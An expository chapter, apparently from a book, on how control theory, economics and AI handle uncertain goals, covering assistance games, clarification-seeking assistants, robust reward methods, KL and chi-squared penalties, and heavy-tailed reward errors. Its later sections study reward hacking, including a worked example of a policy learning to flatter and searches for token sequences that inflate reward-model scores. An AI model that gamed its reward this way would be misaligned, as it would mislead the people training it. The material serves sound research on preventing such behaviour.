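Assistance games and dual control share much the same mathematics, except that the unknown parameter is in the reward in an assistance game and in the plant in dual control. In both, the decision-maker holds a belief about the parameter, and each action changes both the state and the belief. The best plan balances immediate results against learning more about the parameter, and is usually too hard to compute exactly.

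The evidence is different, though. An altimeter measures something the plant determines, but a machine can learn a person's goal only from what she says and does. It needs a model of her to interpret that evidence, so doubt about the goal becomes doubt about a model, with the person as part of the plant. Suppose the machine in the off-switch game gives its action a 60% chance of being good and assumes that the person is wrong 10% of the time. If she blocks the action, the machine lowers that probability to 14%. If she is in fact wrong 40% of the time, the correct figure is 50%.

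Skalse and Abate (2022) address this difficulty in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The standard models assume that people act optimally, or nearly so with random lapses, but Skalse and Abate note that the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex. They work out how far behaviour can depart from each model before a machine using that model draws false conclusions about the reward, much as a control engineer calculates a stability margin.

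Unlike an aircraft, a person can also help the system learn. She may choose an action because it is easy to interpret, as the block-builder could. An aircraft's response to a command doesn't depend on what the autopilot will conclude from it.

### Assistance games in practice

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only on small grids with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried one with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid of blocks, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses 1 for each incorrect one.

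An ordinary reinforcement-learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, the clearest lesson in the data was that placing a block is usually a mistake, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks that PPO has to learn together. A neural network predicts the goal and the person's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan the assistant's moves. The researchers trained both kinds of assistant with a simulated builder, then tested them on houses that neither had seen:

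| Assistant | Share of house completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that learned by imitating people, much as developers train chatbots in the first stage after pretraining. A more realistic simulated builder needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the imitating assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero.

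They then asked real people to build the same house five times. After a practice round, each participant built it alone, with each of the two assistants, and with a human expert, in random order. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were also impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed others like them.

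This is good evidence that a machine can plan with a very large number of possible goals. It does little to answer Carey's objection, because the training and test houses came from the same collection, so the machine's prior was about right by design. The participants could also see the finished house as a transparent blueprint, so they always knew what they wanted.

Language models face the same choice between acting and asking whenever a request is ambiguous. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty and Clarification Requests*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three models that handle images and text to ask for clarification when they were unsure which object a description referred to. Even in this simple task, the models often failed to ask suitable questions when they were uncertain.

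In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant, REVOIR, that uses the calculation from the three-option example. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weighs them against the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to a possible question, estimates how much they would improve the final result, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

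In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as one for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model that earlier researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, almost the same share as an assistant that always asked, but it asked an eleventh as many questions.

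On ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with two methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty, whether or not the answers would improve the result. With one of the language models, these methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions for answers of similar quality. When the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR relied on the corrections and needed fewer clarifications in total, while the other methods needed more. Giving a model more time to reason didn't have the same effect. At any reasoning setting above low, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, apparently because it spent the extra effort composing an answer.

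The users in these tests were language models, each with its intent or preferences written out in advance. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested the system with people, who may not know what they want until they see an answer.

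## Why doubt about dynamics became a field and doubt about goals did not

Researchers began to study doubt about models and doubt about goals at about the same time, but more of them took up the first. Safonov and Fan place the start of the robustness movement in control at MIT in 1975. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot published adaptive utility, their theory of how people learn their own preferences, in the same year, and had presented it at a symposium in October 1974.

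### Two literatures of the same age

Hans Witsenhausen, a control theorist at Bell Laboratories, got there slightly earlier. Witsenhausen (1974), in *On The Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, described an "often overlooked" difficulty in long-range planning, which is that people's later preferences may be incompatible with the ones they started with. His four-page paper appeared in the journal that had printed Athans's tutorial on LQG control two years before. For the next few years, work on the two kinds of doubt ran side by side:

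| Year | Doubt about the model | Doubt about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Honeywell starts the research programme that led to Doyle's counterexample | Witsenhausen on changing preferences |
| 1975 | Wong's thesis on the robustness of LQ regulators | Cyert and DeGroot on adaptive utility |
| 1976 | Edward Davison brings the word "robust" into control theory | Tesfatsion's rule for updating utilities |
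| 1978 | Doyle's counterexample | March on the two guesses |
| 1979 | More than 30 researchers attend the MIT robustness workshop | Kreps on the preference for flexibility |

Isolated remarks on both subjects go back further. In 1955 Herbert Simon pointed out, in a line Houlding quotes, that an organism doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. A decade later, Zames wrote about drawing useful conclusions from coarse information about a system.

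Research on the two kinds of doubt diverged after 1979. Safonov and Fan write that engineers accepted the new ideas almost at once, and by 1982 they had a standard problem, a measure of robustness and a notation for it. By 1993 the literature was large enough for the journal *Automatica* to print a bibliography. Adaptive utility, by contrast, had "received little attention or development" when Houlding took it up in 2008. His review discusses only three later contributions. Cyert and DeGroot had solved problems with at most two decisions in a row, and Houlding extended this to any number 33 years after their paper. In between, *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) still dealt with individual cases, including one in which early spending on exploration is worthwhile because it provides information about one's own tastes.

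Both accounts come from interested parties. Safonov helped to create the field whose rapid success he describes, and a doctoral student has reason to stress that others neglected his topic. Citation counts, though crude, support the same conclusion. EconPapers, an online index of economics research, lists one citation of Witsenhausen's paper and 263 of March's essay. Plenty of people therefore read about uncertain preferences, but they seem to have read the essay mainly as an account of how people and organizations behave, and it didn't lead to a method for computing decisions. Kreps's axioms led to further mathematical work, notably by Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini in 2001, but that work remained a specialist branch of decision theory and never became a standard tool for designers.

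### Failures that nobody could miss

Engineers can discover that a model is wrong when it makes a control loop unstable. This explanation has direct documentary support in engineering, where Safonov and Fan report that the Trident and F-8C studies "jolted" theorists.

Vasile Popov published on a nonlinear kind of robustness in 1964 and Zames in 1966, and Rosenbrock and McMorran warned about simultaneous gain changes in 1971, but this work had had little effect by 1975. The central ideas had been available for about ten years before disappointing designs made people want them. Concern about model error then spread to adaptive control, in which the controller adjusts itself to the plant as it runs, after studies at MIT in 1980 showed that the standard adaptive algorithms could tolerate almost no modelling error.

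Changes in the mathematics complicate the comparison. Safonov and Fan also attribute the slow start to a lack of notation and terminology, which left theorists with nothing precise to work on. Singular values soon filled that gap, but there was no equivalent tool for doubt about goals. In a one-off choice, averaging over the possible utility functions reduces the doubt to a single fixed utility function. Where it doesn't, rival utilities need a common unit, and there was no agreed way to define one.

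The explanation that wrong goals go unnoticed is much harder to document, since people rarely write down why they didn't study something. It also isn't quite true. Cyert and DeGroot built their theory on a person who compares the satisfaction she expected with the satisfaction she got and revises her utility function if they differ. But this works only if the person who set the goal also lives with the result, and the designer of an autopilot usually isn't aboard. Disappointment is also harder to interpret than instability in an aircraft. A diner who doesn't enjoy her steak may like steak less than she thought, or the restaurant may cook it badly, in which case her model was at fault.

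This explanation fits economists less well. Hansen and Sargent adopted robust control about two decades after the engineers' bad results, and no central bank had suffered a comparable accident. But economists had puzzles, such as the high return on shares, that doubt about their models might help explain, and engineers had already worked out the mathematics. The ready-made method may have mattered more to economists than any visible failure.

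### The cost function as a set of dials

Engineers were uncertain about their objectives too, whenever they picked the weights in the quadratic cost. They dealt with this by adjusting the weights until the controller behaved well.

In his 1972 tutorial, Athans says that success depends on the designer's ability to understand the physics and translate requirements into mathematics, after which the computer readily supplies the details. He recommends choosing state variables with a physical meaning, so that the designer can weight each one sensibly, and usually leaving out products of different variables. He also offers a more systematic method, which sets the weights from how steeply the cost used to plan the ideal path rises when the plant strays from that path. This can fail because some of the weights may be negative, which would reward errors instead of penalizing them. Athans presents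 the method as a clue for the designer, who still has to choose the weights.

Harvey and colleagues were blunter in Honeywell's 1979 report. They recall that around 1960 optimal control had promised the best performance, guaranteed stability and design by computer, but with few exceptions practising engineers had not received these benefits. It was unclear how to choose the weights Q and R, and the method had no link to the specifications engineers had to meet, such as stability margins, response time and overshoot. The team set out to supply that link by treating the specifications as the real goal and looking for weights that would achieve them.

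Part of their answer was that most of the apparent choice in the cost makes no difference. For a plant with six state variables and one command, Q has 21 distinct entries and R has one, but only six numbers affect the controller. Suppose, for example, that the cost for a cart on a track penalizes squared position, squared velocity and squared effort equally. The best command is then minus the position minus 1.73 times the velocity. A designer might add a small multiple of position times velocity to the cost. That product is half the rate at which squared position changes, so over a whole run that brings the cart to rest at the target, the extra penalty depends only on where the cart started. No controller can alter it, so designers who disagree about whether to include it would still choose the same gains.

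Harvey and colleagues also tried out weights on the CH-47, a helicopter with two large rotors. The cost for controlling its pitch was

accumulated pitch error² + ρ × effort²

and the trial values of ρ included 900, 9 and 0.09. Lower values made the controller faster. The design model left out the motion of the rotors, and when the team put it back, the controller with ρ at 0.09 was unstable. They could either slow the controller to roughly the speed of the one with ρ at 9 or make it respond less to high frequencies by other means. Choosing the slower controller would have raised the weight on effort a hundredfold, though nobody had decided that effort mattered a hundred times more. The weight would have changed because the model was incomplete.

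The report ends with a procedure for adjusting the weights automatically. The engineer sets upper limits at each frequency on the sensitivity S and the complementary sensitivity T, which govern the effects of disturbances and modelling errors. The computer adds up how far the current controller exceeds the limits, changes the weights a little to reduce that total, and repeats. If some controller can meet the limits, the total can fall to zero. The quadratic cost, which LQG theory treats as the objective, is now an intermediate setting. The limits express the real objective, and the report says only that "we will not dwell on how to choose" them.

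The Honeywell programme therefore began with a question about the objective, but its most famous result, Doyle's counterexample, was about the plant. While looking for weights that would meet the specifications, the team checked whether controllers kept their stability margins with a Kalman filter in the loop, and this work led to the counterexample.

Tuning is well documented. It plausibly removed the need for a theory of uncertain goals, though this is an inference. An engineer who can try another set of weights within the hour has little use for a probability distribution over weights. She knows an acceptable flight when she sees one, or thinks she does, and relies on that judgement instead of such a theory.

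Irreversible choices offer a test of this inference, because nobody can retune after making one. If tuning took the place of theory, theories of uncertain goals should appear in problems with such choices, and some do. Environmental economists have studied whether uncertainty about what later generations will value is a reason to preserve natural resources. The reasoning is the same as for the owner of the unreliable machine. A planner who leaves a forest standing can still fell it once she knows more, but she can't undo the felling.

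Witsenhausen's own proposal was closer to the engineers' habit. Under what he called assumed permanence, a planner acts as if her present preferences will last, then looks at them afresh before the next decision. Houlding sees the practical appeal, since the planner needs no model of how her preferences might change. But she may make early commitments that are hard to undo. Suppose one factory site is worth 10 under today's goal and nothing under a different one, while a more adaptable site is worth 9 under either. Assumed permanence picks the first site, even if a 30% chance that the goal will change makes it worth only 7 on average.

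### Someone else's business

Another explanation is that the expert didn't regard the goal as hers to question. In Harvey and colleagues' report, the goal is given as a specification. The example they call almost universal is a margin of 6 decibels, which means that a loop should stay stable if its gain doubles or halves. Engineers had settled on such figures through experience, partly to cover errors in their models, so a client's request for 6 decibels reflects engineers' doubts about their models as well as the client's own wishes.

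Economists turned the same division of labour into a principle. Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that economics studies how people use scarce means to pursue their ends, and that it is neutral about the ends themselves. If people disagree about ends, he wrote, it is a case of "thy blood or mine", or of live and let live. If they disagree about means, scientific analysis can often settle the matter. An economist who accepts this has a professional reason to work on uncertain models and leave uncertain goals alone. Robbins thought economists could still tell people what a goal would require and whether it was compatible with their other goals, but people would then have to decide for themselves what to do.

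George Stigler and Gary Becker went further in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), proposing that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. Their main reason was that a change in tastes can be made to fit any behaviour, so citing one explains nothing. They preferred to look for differences in prices, incomes and skills. Music was one of their examples. Say a novice gets 2 units of enjoyment from an hour of music and 3 from an hour of cards, so she plays cards. After enough listening, she gets 5 from music and switches. In Stigler and Becker's account, her underlying taste for enjoyment has stayed the same, and she has become better at producing it from music.

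Economists can restate doubt about goals as doubt about models. In this description, Simon's organism knows that it wants enjoyment but doesn't know how much enjoyment cheese will bring. Economists can then use the ordinary theory of learning about the world, and adaptive utility looks unnecessary. Hansen and Sargent restated doubt about goals in this way for utilities that depend on an unknown parameter.

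These norms are easy to document because their defenders published them, but the norms' effect is less certain. Stigler and Becker wrote two years after Cyert and DeGroot, so they can't have caused the initial indifference, though they may have expressed a view that was already common. The norms didn't stop anyone from publishing, but they could make the topic look as if it belonged to psychology, politics or ethics instead.

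### Goals seen from outside

None of these explanations would matter if researchers had studied uncertain goals under other names. There is a good deal of such work, and some of it is older than robust control.

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, reversed the usual problem. Instead of starting with a cost and finding the best controller, he started with a controller and looked for every cost that would make it the best. Take a plant whose single variable grows at a rate equal to its own size, with a command that pushes it back at g times its size. Any g above 1 stabilizes it. The standard equations show that g is optimal if

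q / r = g (g − 2)

where q is the weight on error and r the weight on effort. A gain of 3 is optimal for someone who weights error three times as heavily as effort, and a gain of 4 for someone who weights it eight times as heavily. A gain of 1.5 also stabilizes the plant, but q would have to be negative, so no sensible quadratic cost makes it the best choice.

For plants with one command, Kalman gave explicit conditions for deciding whether such a cost exists, including the inequality |1 + L| ≥ 1. In this example the inequality requires a gain of at least 2, which agrees with the formula. The stability guarantees for LQ regulators depend on the same inequality, so a paper about identifying objectives became one of the foundations of the theory of uncertain plants.

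The RAND Corporation study *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* considered how to recover the criterion from an optimal policy and the constraints on it. In the mid-1960s, researchers working partly under a NASA contract applied the idea to people operating manual controls. They assumed that the operator was optimizing something and tried to compute what. Inverse reinforcement learning, which AI researchers developed from about 2000, addresses the same question.

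Only the analyst is unsure of the goal in this work. Kalman's regulator has fixed gains, and the human operator presumably knows, in some sense, what he is trying to do. The analyst's calculation ends when she finds the cost function, or the family of cost functions, that fits.

The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wanted to learn politicians' goals by asking them. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, he described how an expert could interview politicians about how they would choose between packages of economic results, and fit a preference function to the answers. Suppose a minister is indifferent between 6% inflation with 2% unemployment and 4% inflation with 4% unemployment. If her loss is the square of inflation plus λ times the square of unemployment, λ must be about 1.7. The expert can check this by predicting that she would find 5.3% inflation with 3% unemployment about equally good. If she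 doesn't, the function is wrong.

Frisch expected this to take several rounds. The expert computes the best plan for the politicians' stated preferences and takes it back to them. If they reply that this wasn't really what they wanted, he revises the preference function and tries again, until they accept a plan or he has to tell them that they can't have everything they insist on. This comes closer than Kalman's problem to people doubting their own goal, because the politicians discover what they want partly by seeing the plan their stated preferences produce. But the method is still the engineer's tuning, done by two people instead of one. Each calculation uses a single fixed preference function, which is revised only in the conversations between calculations. Decision analysts, who advise people on choices with several conflicting aims, made a profession of similar interviews, and Ralph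 Keeney and Howard Raiffa published a standard text on it in 1976.

Monetary economists have modeled uncertainty about a central bank's goals. In a 1985 paper by David Backus and John Driffill, the bank knows its own goals, but the public doesn't know whether it is averse to inflation or would like to use surprise inflation to raise output. Suppose people see a 20% chance that the bank is the tough, inflation-averse type, and a soft bank would keep inflation low half the time. One period of low inflation raises that chance to 33%, a second raises it to 50%, and a single period of high inflation reduces it to zero. A soft bank therefore has a reason to keep inflation low for a while to protect its reputation.

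Alex Cukierman and Allan Meltzer came a little closer to describing a central bank that doubts its own goals. In their 1986 model, a policy-maker's desire to stimulate the economy drifts over time, and the public tries to infer that desire from money growth, which she controls imperfectly. She can't be certain what she will want in later years, but she always knows what she wants now and acts on it. She may even prefer imprecise control because it hides her changes of aim.

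Models in which the decision-maker is unsure of her own goals are much rarer. Houlding describes one by White that is almost the reverse of robust control. The decision-maker knows exactly what each action will lead to, but the weights she places on different results may change from one stage to the next. White considered weights that change at random, in her favour, or so as to leave her as badly off as possible. The last is a worst-case rule applied to goals instead of plants.

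Houlding also reports work by Urszula Chajewska and colleagues on an adviser who must recommend a decision before learning all of her client's preferences. They treat the client's utility function as a random quantity and work out which question to ask next, stopping when one option is clearly best. The adviser starts as an observer, like Kalman's analyst or Frisch's expert. But she also has to choose on the client's behalf, so when she is uncertain about the client's goal, she is uncertain about the goal she is supposed to pursue.

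## Worst-case methods applied to uncertain reward functions in AI

Unlike an adviser, who can keep questioning her client until one option is clearly best, the designer of an AI system usually has to settle on a reward function before training starts. The system may then find behaviour that earns a high reward but that nobody wanted, which AI researchers call reward hacking. One safeguard is to treat the reward as a control engineer treats the plant. The designer keeps her best estimate, considers a set of possible errors in it, and guards against the worst of them. This approach is easier to compute for rewards than for the plant, and a standard method of training language models already amounts to it.

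### Uncertain dynamics and uncertain rewards

Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, usually describes the task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a list of states, a list of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The transition probabilities are the plant and the reward is the objective. A policy's expected total reward is

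Σ n(s, a) r(s, a)

Here n(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later times counting less if the machine discounts future rewards.

In a robust Markov decision process, the designer has a set of possible transition probabilities, reward functions, or both, and looks for the policy with the highest total reward in the worst case. Garud Iyengar published a theory of such problems in 2005, as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, note that robust reinforcement learning usually concerns errors in the transitions and that only some work has considered errors in the reward.

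Yet uncertain rewards are easier to handle than uncertain transitions. An error in r leaves the counts n unchanged, so the total falls in proportion to the error, while an error in the transitions changes how often the policy reaches every later state. For example, a machine that earns 1 unit a day and has a 10% chance of breaking down for good at the end of each day runs for 10 days and earns 10 units on average. If the daily reward could be 0.1 lower, the worst average total is 9, and if it could be 0.2 lower, it is 8. If the chance of a breakdown could be as high as 20%, the worst average total is 5, and at 30% it is 3.3.

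With many states, the worst transition out of one state depends on the values of the states it might lead to, and those values depend on the worst transitions further on. The usual algorithms therefore solve a small minimization problem for every state on every pass. This works only if the errors in different states can vary independently, a condition called rectangularity. Without this or a similar condition, the problem can be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves large cases efficiently.

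### A set of rewards becomes a penalty

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved that a designer who knows the transitions can skip the search for the worst reward. She can use the estimated reward and subtract a penalty that depends only on the policy. Let π(a) be the probability of taking action a in some state, and let e(a) be the error in its reward. The penalty in that state is

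max over e of −Σ π(a) e(a)

If the squared errors in a state can add up to at most α², this becomes

α × √( Σ π(a)² )

A machine might have to choose between one action with an estimated reward of 1 and another with 0.8, with α at 0.5. If it always takes the first, the whole error falls on that action in the worst case, and the reward drops to 0.5. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, the estimated reward is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.35, so the worst case is 0.55. The best policy takes the first action about 65% of the time, for a worst case of 0.56. Mixing helps because an error in one action's estimated reward then matters only for the fraction of the time the machine takes that action.

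The shape of the set of possible reward functions matters as much as its size. If each action's reward could separately be wrong by up to 0.5, the worst case would subtract 0.5 from the reward for every action. Policies that run equally long would lose the same total, so the worst-case method would choose the same policy as maximizing the estimated reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also object to such uniform bounds because, in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the designer's reward is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in certain states.

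Subtracting a penalty from the reward is a routine step, which researchers call regularization. Derman and colleagues extended the result to uncertain transitions, where the penalty also depends on the values of the states, and compared computing times on a 5 by 5 grid with two rewarded squares. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, added learning tasks on a 10 by 10 grid and in simulated physical systems, including a cart that balances a pole:

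| Task | No robustness | Penalty | Worst case solved directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a fixed policy, small grid | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Finding the best policy, small grid | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 98 to 119 s |
| One learning step, larger grid | 1.2 µs | 7.7 µs | 30,000 µs |
| One learning step, cart and pole | 0.25 ms | 0.83 ms | 7.7 ms |

On the small grid, the penalty gave the same value for the fixed policy as the direct method and was about 2,700 times faster to compute. Both rewards and transitions were uncertain in that comparison, so it doesn't show how much time the penalty saves when only rewards are uncertain.

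To test robustness, Derman and colleagues changed the plant after training. On the larger grid, where a rover had to reach a goal without hitting rocks, they raised the chance that it would move in a random direction. In the physical tasks, they altered quantities such as gravity, sometimes abruptly during a run. The machine trained with the penalty did about as well as the one that solved the worst case directly, and both usually performed better than the ordinary one. Although the work begins with reward uncertainty, these tests changed only the dynamics, not the reward.

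### The KL penalty as a worst case

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences as a score, and the language model then trains to earn high scores. The reward model is never quite right. The usual precaution is to penalize the language model for departing from the reference policy, which is its own behaviour before this stage. Training maximizes

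E[r] − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the new policy, π₀ the reference policy, r the score, and KL the relative entropy of π from π₀. β is the price of departing from the reference policy. (It has nothing to do with the discount factor that economists call β.)

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which reward errors this penalty protects against. Let d(x) be the amount by which the reward model overrates answer x. The set contains every error for which

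E₀[exp(d/β)] ≤ 1

where E₀ is the average over the reference policy's answers. The penalty β × KL equals the largest average overrating that any error in this set can produce under the new policy.

The proof takes a few lines. Let w(x) = π₀(x) exp(d(x)/β). The condition means that the w's add up to at most 1. Since log z is never greater than z − 1,

Σ π log(w/π) ≤ Σ w − 1 ≤ 0

The left side equals E[d]/β − KL, with the average taken under π, so E[d] can't exceed β × KL. It reaches that limit when w equals π, which gives the worst-case error

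d = β log(π/π₀)

The penalized score is therefore the lowest true reward that the policy could be earning, over all errors in the set.

Suppose the reference policy gives an honest answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time. The reward model scores honesty 0 and flattery 1, and β is 0.5. The best policy under the penalty flatters 45% of the time. Its average score is 0.45 and the penalty is 0.20, which leaves 0.25. In the worst case, the reward model overrates flattery by 0.75 and underrates honesty by 0.25, so the true reward for each is 0.25. Flattering more or less often would then not increase the policy's average true reward.

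This set of errors relies on some strong assumptions. The exponential condition implies that the reward model doesn't overrate the reference policy's answers on average. It also limits the overrating of any one answer to β log(1/p), where p is that answer's probability under the reference policy. This limit rises slowly as answers become rarer. With β at 0.5, it is 1.15 for an answer that the reference policy gives one time in ten, and 6.9 for one that it gives once in a million.

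A higher β protects against larger errors but lowers the guaranteed reward. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the errors on a grid where a machine gets 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the worst-case error lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

In Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences, the imagined opponent chooses the probabilities and is penalized for distorting them, whereas here the machine chooses the probabilities through its policy and is penalized for departing from the reference policy. In the even-odds gamble on 0 or 1, with a penalty weight of 1, the opponent raised the chance of the bad outcome to 73%. With the same weight, a language model whose reference policy gives answers scoring 0 and 1 equally often would raise the chance of the better answer to 73%, for a penalized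 score of 0.62. The language model's imagined opponent changes only the rewards. Distrust of the economic model means a low θ, the weight on the opponent's penalty, while distrust of the reward means a high β, the weight on the machine's penalty.

### Errors with heavy tails

Both formulas depend on the average of an exponential and break down when that average is infinite. In Hansen and Sargent's case, this happens when losses have no limit and θ is too low. With a learned reward, it happens when scores have no upper limit and very high ones are not rare enough.

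A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if scores under the reference policy have such a tail, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

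Their construction raises the chance of a score above t to c/t and scales down everything else. This adds at least about c to the average when t is large. Take c = 10, and compare a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is exp(−t):

| Tail of the scores | Target | Chance under the reference policy | New chance | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
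| Heavy | above 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.001% | 0.0003 |
| Light | above 1,000 | exp(−1,000) | 1% | 9.9 |
| Light | above 1,000,000 | exp(−1,000,000) | 0.001% | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, aiming at rarer and more extreme answers shrinks the penalty towards zero while the gain stays the same. With the light tail, the KL divergence stays at about 10, so the gain exceeds the penalty only if the penalty's weight, β, is below 1.

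The worst-case result remains true, but heavy-tailed errors lie outside the set it covers. A designer can often bring an error into the set by subtracting a constant k from it, which weakens the guarantee by k. If the reward model's errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β is 0.5, then k is 1. For heavy-tailed errors, the average of exp(d/β) is infinite at every β, so subtracting a constant cannot bring them into the set.

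The effect of training on the true value depends on where the high scores come from. Kwa and colleagues treat the score as the sum of the true value and an error. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value doesn't, a policy can earn an enormous score while its answers are worth no more than the reference policy's. If the two are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the true value without limit. For example, if both are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 0.5, training raises the average score by 4, 2 of which is true value.

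This good result requires independence. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the reward model errs only on answers of middling quality. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero, yet almost all of the very highest scores go to middling answers.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the units of text that language models process), and Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Producing it 1% of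 the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of more than 13.

Catastrophic Goodhart therefore seems unlikely with these two reward models. But the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Leo Gao and colleagues had earlier found that too much optimization against small reward models lowers the true reward, which light tails alone would not explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are not independent. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why training on imperfect rewards succeeds.

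A designer could rule out heavy tails by capping the score, but this can introduce a new error if very large rewards or penalties are sometimes correct. A stock-trading system with a capped score, for example, could treat a large loss and a ruinous one as equally bad.

### Stronger penalties

Another remedy is to penalize rare answers more heavily. When an answer's probability rises from p to a, the KL penalty is about a log(a/p), while the chi-squared divergence is about a²/p. For the two heavy-tailed rows in the table, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 and 100 million, so the penalty for the manoeuvre grows as its target becomes rarer.

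The chi-squared divergence also has a simple interpretation as a worst case. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference policy to a new one can raise the average error by at most

√(chi-squared) × standard deviation of the error

with the standard deviation measured on the reference policy's answers. An error with the heavy tail in the table has a standard deviation of 0.87. If the designer keeps chi-squared at or below 1, the average error can't rise by more than 0.87, even though the KL penalty offers no protection against the same error.

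Building on this idea, Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than under the base policy. In one of their examples, a few autonomous cars help to regulate traffic. The true goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. Higher average speed goes with a shorter commute when people drive normally, but making cars wait before joining the road could raise average speed while lengthening the total commute.

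If ρ is the correlation, and both rewards are measured in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(chi-squared)

With a correlation ρ of 0.8, a policy that gains 1 on the proxy at a chi-squared of 1 gains at least 0.2 in true reward. A policy's gain on the proxy can't exceed √(chi-squared), so the guarantee is positive only if ρ is above about 0.71. The inequality therefore can't guarantee a gain in true reward for a proxy with a correlation of 0.5, though such a proxy may work well in practice.

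Penalties on states and actions measure how far the states and actions reached by the trained policy diverge from those reached by a reference policy, while standard language-model training compares only the probabilities of actions. The difference matters when a slight change in an action has a very different result, as when a driver near a cliff turns the wheel a little. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language-model training, penalties on states and actions gave a higher true reward than penalties on actions alone. Penalties based on chi-squared divergence were generally less sensitive to the penalty's strength than those based on KL divergence, and often gave a higher true reward. Except in language-model training, the experimenters could write down the true reward and hide it from the machine, which a designer facing a real reward problem can't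 do.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a family of penalties called Rényi divergences. The order of the divergence sets how harshly it penalizes rare answers. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and order 2 is the logarithm of 1 plus chi-squared. They prove that for a broad class of heavy tails, limiting a divergence of order above 1 also limits how far the average score can rise. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its score. At order 2, the multiplier is proportional to the amount by which the score exceeds a threshold. With a penalty weight β of 1 and a threshold of 0, the multiplier for a score of 10 is about 8,100 times the multiplier for a score of 1 under the KL penalty, and 10 times under the order-2 penalty.

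Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a reward model with 0.5 billion, and judged the results with a stronger reward model that they kept out of training. Common reward models seem to have light tails, so they created heavy ones by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. At the 10th power, a score of 2 becomes 1,024, but the ranking of the answers stays the same. They compared orders 1 to 10 for up to 1,500 training steps and tested on 128 prompts. Higher orders reduced the inflation of extreme scores, and the training reward agreed better with the stronger model's scores than under the KL penalty. They found the same when they attacked the reward model with chosen token sequences.

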